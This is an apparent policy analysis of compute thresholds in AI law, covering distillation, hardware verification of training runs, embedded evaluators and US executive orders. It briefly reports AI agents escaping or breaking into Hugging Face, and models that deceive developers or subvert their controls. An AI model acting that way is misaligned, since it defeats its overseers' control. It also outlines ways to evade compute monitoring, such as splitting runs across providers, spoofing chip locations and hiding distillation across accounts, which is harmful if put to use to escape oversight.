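In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher's worked answers include the steps to a result, which ordinary text often leaves out. If the student's developer can also see the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, each example carries more information than the correct token alone. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can cut training compute by up to about 90 per cent. A model that would take 8 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might then take 8 × 10^24 and fall below the EU threshold.

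A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but the total would often be meaningless. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training that teacher might have taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Counting only the compute used to generate the text would add about 2 per cent of the teacher's training compute, while counting all of the training compute would put many small, weak students over the threshold.

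The student model's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher. Anyone can pay to send questions to a hosted model and train on the replies, often against the provider's terms. In its framework, Anthropic proposes a channel for developers to report such "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. These reports could reveal student models that compute thresholds would miss, although a careful copier can make detection harder by spreading the questions over many accounts.

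### Narrow models

Some dangerous models need hardly any compute. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small drug-discovery company. The researchers changed software that normally penalised toxic molecules so that it rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's server, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and producing a nerve agent is much harder than designing one. But no practical compute threshold would have singled out their software.

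The 2023 executive order tried to address part of this problem by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no such threshold, and they define frontier models as general-purpose, so they would not cover a specialised chemistry model of any size. This omission matters more for weapons risks than for loss of control. A program that only designs molecules cannot disable a monitor or copy itself to another computer, so general-purpose systems are still the most likely to escape control.

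### What the laws count

The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. A developer with a model just below 10^26 operations could have improved it through heavy fine-tuning instead of training a new model above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they found that general performance improved measurably, by about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent. The EU and the American states have since adopted a simpler rule that counts all later training.

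There are other gaps. The savings in the table are estimates by Pistillo and Villalobos, and the last column is an interpretation of the EU and state rules.

| Method | Possible saving in training compute | Does the law count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 90 per cent | Partly: the EU counts generating synthetic data, but the teacher's own training is a separate matter |
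| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | 20 to 76 per cent | Mostly, since the original run counts |
| More computation for each answer | About 99 per cent, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times more | No |

California's law has a further gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and another adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the threshold. However, a company is a frontier developer only if it itself uses, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. This rule sensibly protects small firms that adapt large models, but it arguably leaves neither company with any duties for the finished model.

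A developer could also divide the work among several models. It might train five specialists with 3 × 10^25 operations each, or 1.5 × 10^26 in total, and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. Regulators could treat the five as one model because customers use them as one product, but the laws are unclear on this. Training one model at several sites is a different problem, because the operations still count toward one total but are difficult to detect.

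A company's incentive to stay under a compute threshold depends on which requirements it would avoid. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warned in 2024 that a threshold rewards developers for staying under it even if their models are no less dangerous. A company that spends over $170 million on a training run has little reason to weaken its model just to avoid publishing a safety framework. It would have much more reason to do so if crossing the threshold meant a long wait for approval.

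### The dispute over 10^25

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, training runs that only a few laboratories could once afford become common. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

This became a political argument in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Stanciuc, 2026: *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The next day David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked on social media whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually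 sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026: *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small rivals. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about half as many operations, roughly 5 × 10^26, but the proposed threshold is still clearly below the frontier.

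Anthropic does not dispute that the draft is its own. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said it translates the June framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The framework uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, but it covers only developers that also pass its test of revenue or research spending. A start-up that spent $17 million on a training run of that size, and had little revenue or other research spending, would have no duties under the framework.

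Sacks's objection is therefore good against a 10^25 threshold alone, but much weaker against the framework's combined test. It could still apply to some established software companies, though "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. The combined test would cover a company that earned $500 million a year from AI features and trained its own modest model, even if that model was far behind the best.

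Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large-scale harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws (see the section on legal and political obstacles). Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a bill can cover too many companies and still demand too little of the most important ones.

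### Changing the threshold over time

Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so a legislature that wants to keep covering those abilities has to lower its compute threshold and regulate more companies every year. If it wants to regulate only the leading companies, it has to raise the threshold as large training runs become more common, and accept that abilities which once seemed to need supervision will spread unsupervised.

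A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, or about 5 × 10^25 today. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover around 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. But companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, so the regulator would need confidential reports to calculate the threshold. The rule also makes sense only if a model's abilities become less dangerous when someone trains a larger one. That is partly true of hacking, if defenders use the newer model to repair their software, but a recipe for a biological weapon stays just as dangerous.

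According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This rule would have kept the ability threshold fixed while the compute needed to reach it fell. However, developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and benchmarks become less useful for measuring ability as models reach the top scores. Legislators replaced the rule with a numerical threshold for an agency to update.

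Having an agency update the threshold is less elegant but probably more workable. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California policy group that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to change. The European Commission can already do this. The FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise the threshold, which would correct just one of the two faults.

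### Regulating companies

Adding a revenue or spending test keeps small firms out of a law, but it doesn't extend the law to dangerous models trained with little compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a blueprint for federal law in August 2026 that covers only a handful of well-resourced developers and keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the same threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

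The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to go further and regulate mainly the company, which lawyers call entity-based regulation. The duties would begin when a developer's yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount, whatever the size of any single model. They would mostly concern the company's procedures and activities. The proposal keeps a smaller role for rules about particular models and uses.

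This would close several of the gaps described above. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting its work among five models or moving computation from training to answering, because all of it would appear in the same budget. This approach also suits dangers that arise inside the company, such as the theft of weights or an agent that escapes during a test. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would have come under OpenAI's duties from its first day of training.

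Spending is an even cruder measure of danger than compute. A large company might spend billions on AI for advertising and driverless cars without building anything that could help make a weapon, while a small one could distil a dangerous model for a few million dollars. LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, at least for now. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both combine the two kinds of threshold. That seems best for the leading laboratories, but it would still not cover a small company that copies their work.

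### Testing abilities directly

Capability tests could catch a distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. They would work best alongside the threshold, as a second way to bring a model under the law. The EU already has a second way, since the Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold. To keep costs down, a regulator could start with public benchmarks, then ask for proper tests if a small model scored as well on programming and biology as models already subject to the law.

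Such tests also have to account for inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count it towards the threshold, but nobody can know before a model's release how much its users will use. It would be easier to test each model with as much computation as a determined attacker could plausibly buy. The results would need updating as computation gets cheaper, since an attack that costs $1 million to find today might cost $100,000 in a few years.

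Thorough tests still can't replace a first filter. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, most of them minor variations on others.

### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler proposed compute only as an initial filter. Such a filter has to be inexpensive to apply, usable early and roughly accurate, and training compute meets the first two conditions better than any other available measure.

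A compute threshold may still cover the models that matter most. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better methods help the largest developers as well as the small ones. The company with the most compute will therefore usually be the first to reach a new and dangerous ability, and others will follow as the compute required falls. If a threshold covers the leader, the government learns of the ability while few people have it. If the compute required fell to a third each year, the government would have about two years to repair software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies before a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute caught up. Distillation could shorten that interval considerably, because a developer copying the leader's model does not have to rediscover the leader's methods.

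A compute threshold needs to be more accurate when crossing it has more serious consequences. The developer of a harmless model above a reporting threshold has some extra paperwork, but a compute cap would ban the same model, whatever tests might show. The evidence on distillation and inference is therefore a more serious objection to the caps that Aguirre and MIRI propose than to the laws now in force. Aguirre tries to address this objection with a separate limit on running speed, and MIRI with a ban on some research.

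A compute threshold is only a rough filter, but it still has to be updated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that an agency revises every year will be out of date by a factor of three at most, while one that Congress leaves unchanged for five years will be out of date by a factor of 243.

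## How a regulator could check what is being trained

All five laws that use compute thresholds leave developers to count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. A developer whose training run took 1.1 × 10^26 operations could put the total at 9 × 10^25 and stay outside California's law, because the state has no independent way to check.

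### What a regulator has to know

Verification means confirming a claim with evidence that does not depend on the honesty of whoever made it. To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator has to know who holds enough chips to cross it, whether those chips are training a model or doing other work, and whether the total compute the developer reports is accurate.

Checking a training run can expose trade secrets, because a full record of the run would show a competitor how large the model is and how the company trained it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore includes protecting proprietary information in its definition of AI verification. The ideal check would confirm one fact, for instance that a run stayed below 10^26 operations, and disclose nothing else. No current method does this for a frontier training run, so regulators have to choose between weak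 evidence and intrusive access.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Runs that developers declare | False totals and secret runs | Yes |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Who rents a lot of computing power | Companies with their own chips; work split among providers | Partly |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is probably training AI | Deliberate disguise | Yes, if the provider cooperates |
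| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Unrecorded sales; what the chips compute | Feasible soon |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip computes | Feasible soon |
| Functions built into chips | The number of operations, in principle | Older chips; skilled tampering | No |
| Physical inspection | The chips and records at a site | Undeclared sites; activity between visits | Yes |

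### Reports, records and inspections

A company's report is more useful when a regulator can compare it with other records. Suppose the example cluster of 100,000 H100s runs for 29 days, and the electricity supplier confirms that it drew full power throughout. At its peak speed, the cluster could have carried out 2.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company reports 10^25, or 4 per cent of that peak, it would have to explain why the figure is so low, but 9 × 10^25, or 36 per cent, is believable. At 40 per cent, the run would have reached the American thresholds. A regulator can therefore use electricity records to catch a big lie, but not to settle a close case. The records also can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

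Cloud providers could do some of the checking. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and a similar rule for cloud providers would make them record each customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers, and SB 1047 would have required them for anyone who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so they could warn the authorities when a customer reaches some fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

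At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If the warning came at half that number, a customer who divided the run equally among three providers would use 23 million chip-hours at each and never set it off. Money launderers break up large deposits in the same way to avoid bank reports. Providers would have to pool their records to notice the split. Identity checks also do not cover a company that owns its data centres.

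Workload classification means inferring what a cluster is doing from outside signs, such as its power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. In one set of tests, classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms if training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 other jobs. The flags would still help a regulator decide where to look. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Classifiers could also mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use, because a model generating attempts at a task looks much like a model answering customers.

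Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with purchase records, read the logs and question the engineers. But inspections take a lot of skilled labour, and inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit. A domestic regulator could probably deter most companies by combining inspections with heavy penalties for false reports and protection for whistleblowers, since many employees would have to stay silent to conceal a frontier training run.

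### Knowing where the chips are

A registry would identify every advanced chip and record each owner from the factory to the scrapyard. This is practical because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer in 2023. Registry entries could be inaccurate, however, so inspectors would also need a way to tell whether a chip has left its registered site.

Location checks use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored on it and sends back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal could have made a longer round trip in that time. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in mainland China. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer,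 a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device close to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Congress may soon require something like this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),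 which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia already sells part of what the bill would need. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because customers run the tool themselves, it would provide only weak evidence against a customer who is smuggling chips.

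The bill may also produce weaker checks than its sponsors want. The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department could choose "periodic" audits at the buyer's site instead of location signals. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it in its rules without a change to the bill. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip computes, so the bill would help enforce export controls much more than compute thresholds.

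### Functions built into chips

Engineers have proposed several ways for a chip to count its own operations. The cheapest would use counters already in Nvidia's H100. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, so they would suit a regulator that trusts the owner and wants to catch honest mistakes.

A more ambitious design would scatter thousands of security circuits across the chip to enforce computing licences like those in Aguirre's plan. Each circuit would disable part of the chip once the licensed amount of computation ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5 per cent to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage to extract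 the key or corrupt the count.

The most secure proposal puts a separate processor between the AI chip and everything it connects to, inside a case that erases the processor's keys if anyone opens it. This processor could certify how many operations the chip had carried out without revealing the model. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Another approach is to check the training itself. During a run, the chips would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and record a short fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. If a developer had secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for another run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The sample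 has to come from a complete list of chips, so this method depends on a reliable registry. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

None of these methods is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. A programme that began today would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Experts disagree widely about whether such mechanisms could work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

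### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model deceives its developer. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks year-round, reading internal records and questioning staff. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

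Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic used that right heavily in November. METR was free to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

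Evaluators with this access can learn things that compute records don't show. They can test intermediate versions of a model during training, find out whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, and ask an engineer what an experiment was for. Someone would have to ask that question to enforce a government cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. Anthropic also lets evaluators see information about compute and training that it will not publish, so they could confirm a reported total while keeping the details confidential.

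Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't replace this access, because they come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do this kind of work itself, but the break-in does support it.

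Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each gets the material its assessment needs, which may include source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

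Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. These terms are tolerable for a study of one training run, but they would be poorly suited to checking whether a company had told the government about all its training runs, because an assessor who sees only agreed material cannot find what the company left out.

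Unlike all these evaluators, bank supervisors have the legal power to demand documents and order a bank to change its practices. METR and Apollo have only the rights that a company grants them. Legal powers are not always enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation. A law could at least stop a company from ending the arrangement when the findings became awkward.

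Evaluators also need something definite to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran a test, or that a monitor covers all its internal agents. But there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, so whether it is safe remains a matter of judgement.

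### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods depend on frontier training happening in a few large, tightly connected clusters, but a company could divide the example cluster among ten sites. Each would hold 10,000 chips, draw about 14 megawatts and reach 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the speed at which the 2023 executive order required owners to report a cluster. A regulator could still detect the run by adding up chips by owner instead of by building, unless the owner had used several companies to hide its ownership.

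Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately for a while and exchange adjustments to the weights occasionally. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised once every 38 minutes. If each site sends one byte per parameter at that interval, it needs about 35 megabits per second on average, which many home connections can provide. The executive order counted machines as one cluster only if they were joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, nearly 3,000 times that rate.

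These runs are still far smaller than frontier runs. A model with 10 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^22 operations to train on a trillion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the American thresholds. According to research that Ansari cites, it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the largest runs. For now, the method is a bigger threat to a strict cap like the 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement than to a threshold of 10^26. A run on volunteers' own machines would also be hard to stop, because no single owner could switch it off.

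### Chips in another country

A developer can rent chips abroad, where a regulator usually can't inspect the data centre or question its staff. This weakens rules about training a model more than rules about selling one. The EU's duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it was trained, so the Commission can demand documents as a condition of doing business there. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run, or prevent the theft of the model's weights, lacks that leverage over a developer that never intends to sell in its territory.

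The United States has extra influence because it can attach conditions to the chips its companies export. Cloud providers could also agree to apply the same identity checks everywhere, but customers who wanted to avoid the checks would look for a provider that had not agreed.

### Agreements between states

Haydn Belfield has proposed two international institutions based on the control of nuclear weapons. An International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A Secure Chips Agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Countries that joined the chips agreement would get access to advanced chips.

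The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. Only certified developers from participating countries could use large-scale computing. The Board notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a few governments and companies could credibly offer access on these terms.

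That incentive is strong for a country that must import its chips and much weaker for China, which is trying to make its own. In one economic model from Ansari's survey, very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's chip industry. If chip production spreads to more countries, the threat of exclusion will lose its force, possibly before engineers have finished the chip-level tools that a treaty needs.

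Verification is harder between rival states than within one, because the state itself may be cheating. A domestic regulator can search offices, prosecute executives and protect employees who report them. A foreign inspector can do none of this, and a determined government could order its companies, cloud providers and electricity suppliers to give the same false account. It could also take chips apart in specialised laboratories. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a state, and considers a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture the greater danger. Since no hardware can withstand every attack, the realistic aim would be hardware that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do.

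Each side would also suspect the other of using the equipment to spy, so both would need to be able to examine its design. Governments would find remote off-switches even harder to accept. Some chip proposals would let foreign governments disable a country's data centres, whereas the IAEA cannot remotely shut down a country's reactors. Requiring several governments to consent would reduce the risk of abuse but would not remove the objection.

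The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests less intrusive equipment, such as sealed meters outside the chips that could report power use and network traffic, but not what the chips were computing. Rival states could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for sensitive tests. An agreement reached in the next few years would have to rely on declared sites, inspections and meters like these. These methods could support a limit on clusters the size of the example, which draws 140 megawatts. They would be nearly useless for finding a hidden cluster of slightly more than 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft, because a cluster that small draws only about as much power as three home chargers for electric cars.

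## Legal and political obstacles

A regulator can use company reports, inspections and electricity records without new technology, but it needs legal authority to demand them. In the United States, the White House opposes binding rules for AI developers, companies could challenge such rules in court, and Congress may override existing state laws. Other objections apply in any country, above all the fear that countries that restrict AI will fall behind those that don't.

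### The two executive orders

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order says that state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their state's borders.

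An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order instead directs the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, puts some states' broadband funding at risk, and directs officials to draft a federal law. The department has since intervened in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case will reveal little about what will happen to SB 53.

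The order would exempt some state laws, including those on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*. That exception would protect a moratorium like New York's, but probably not SB 53, which uses compute only to determine which developers it covers.

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Because the threshold is based on capability, it could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. But it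 measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking and very good at deceiving its developer.

A clause in the signed order rules out the drug-style approval that Kevin Hassett had suggested, providing that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A draft from May contained the same clause, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that Trump worried the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness.

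The clause against licensing has limited legal force. It stops officials from using this order as authority to require licenses, but it does not remove powers that Congress granted elsewhere, such as the export controls used against Anthropic that same month. A later president could revoke the clause, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. The clause's importance is political, because it shows that this president would probably veto such a law.

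The order may still make stronger rules easier to adopt. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but stresses the institutions it builds, and a later statute could make the same tests compulsory. But outsiders know little about how the review works, and on 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them. It has less reason to hide the procedure, which outsiders would need to see to tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

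### The White House Accord

The administration responded to the summer's incidents with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they begin earlier than most duties under the state laws.

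The Accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

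Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this kind of self-regulation a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open.

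Voluntary promises can have some legal force. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised an audit and never carried it out could face a government lawsuit. Investors could sue over false statements about safety. In a negligence case, a court might treat a standard accepted by the whole industry as evidence of reasonable care. But these remedies apply only after something has gone wrong, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. No official can use the Accord to demand a better audit or stop a release, and a company that abandoned it openly would break no law. The signatories accept that legislating the measures may eventually make sense.

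Sacks argues that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security, while safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in will test part of his argument. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime statute and reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. If they win, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the Accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. The government would then at least learn of a danger in time to act.

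Antitrust law limits what companies can promise one another. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Rivals can usually defend a shared testing method more easily than an agreement to delay their products. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a special exemption suggests. An exemption would still help companies coordinate the pace of development, since their lawyers may advise against any agreement that is only arguably legal.

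### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and it can choose how far to do so. It can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. If Congress required only published safety plans, Illinois could keep requiring yearly outside audits under a floor, but not under a ceiling that covered audits.

The White House and many technology companies want a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules, because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state. Most states and safety advocates prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed, and would rather have no federal law than a weak one that blocks stricter state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The House draft of June 2026 proposed another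 bar, this time for three years, on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The complaint that state laws conflict is weak at present for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and passing the Illinois audit doesn't break any other state's rules. The complaint would be much stronger if one state required a test that another forbade, or if several states each required their own approval before release.

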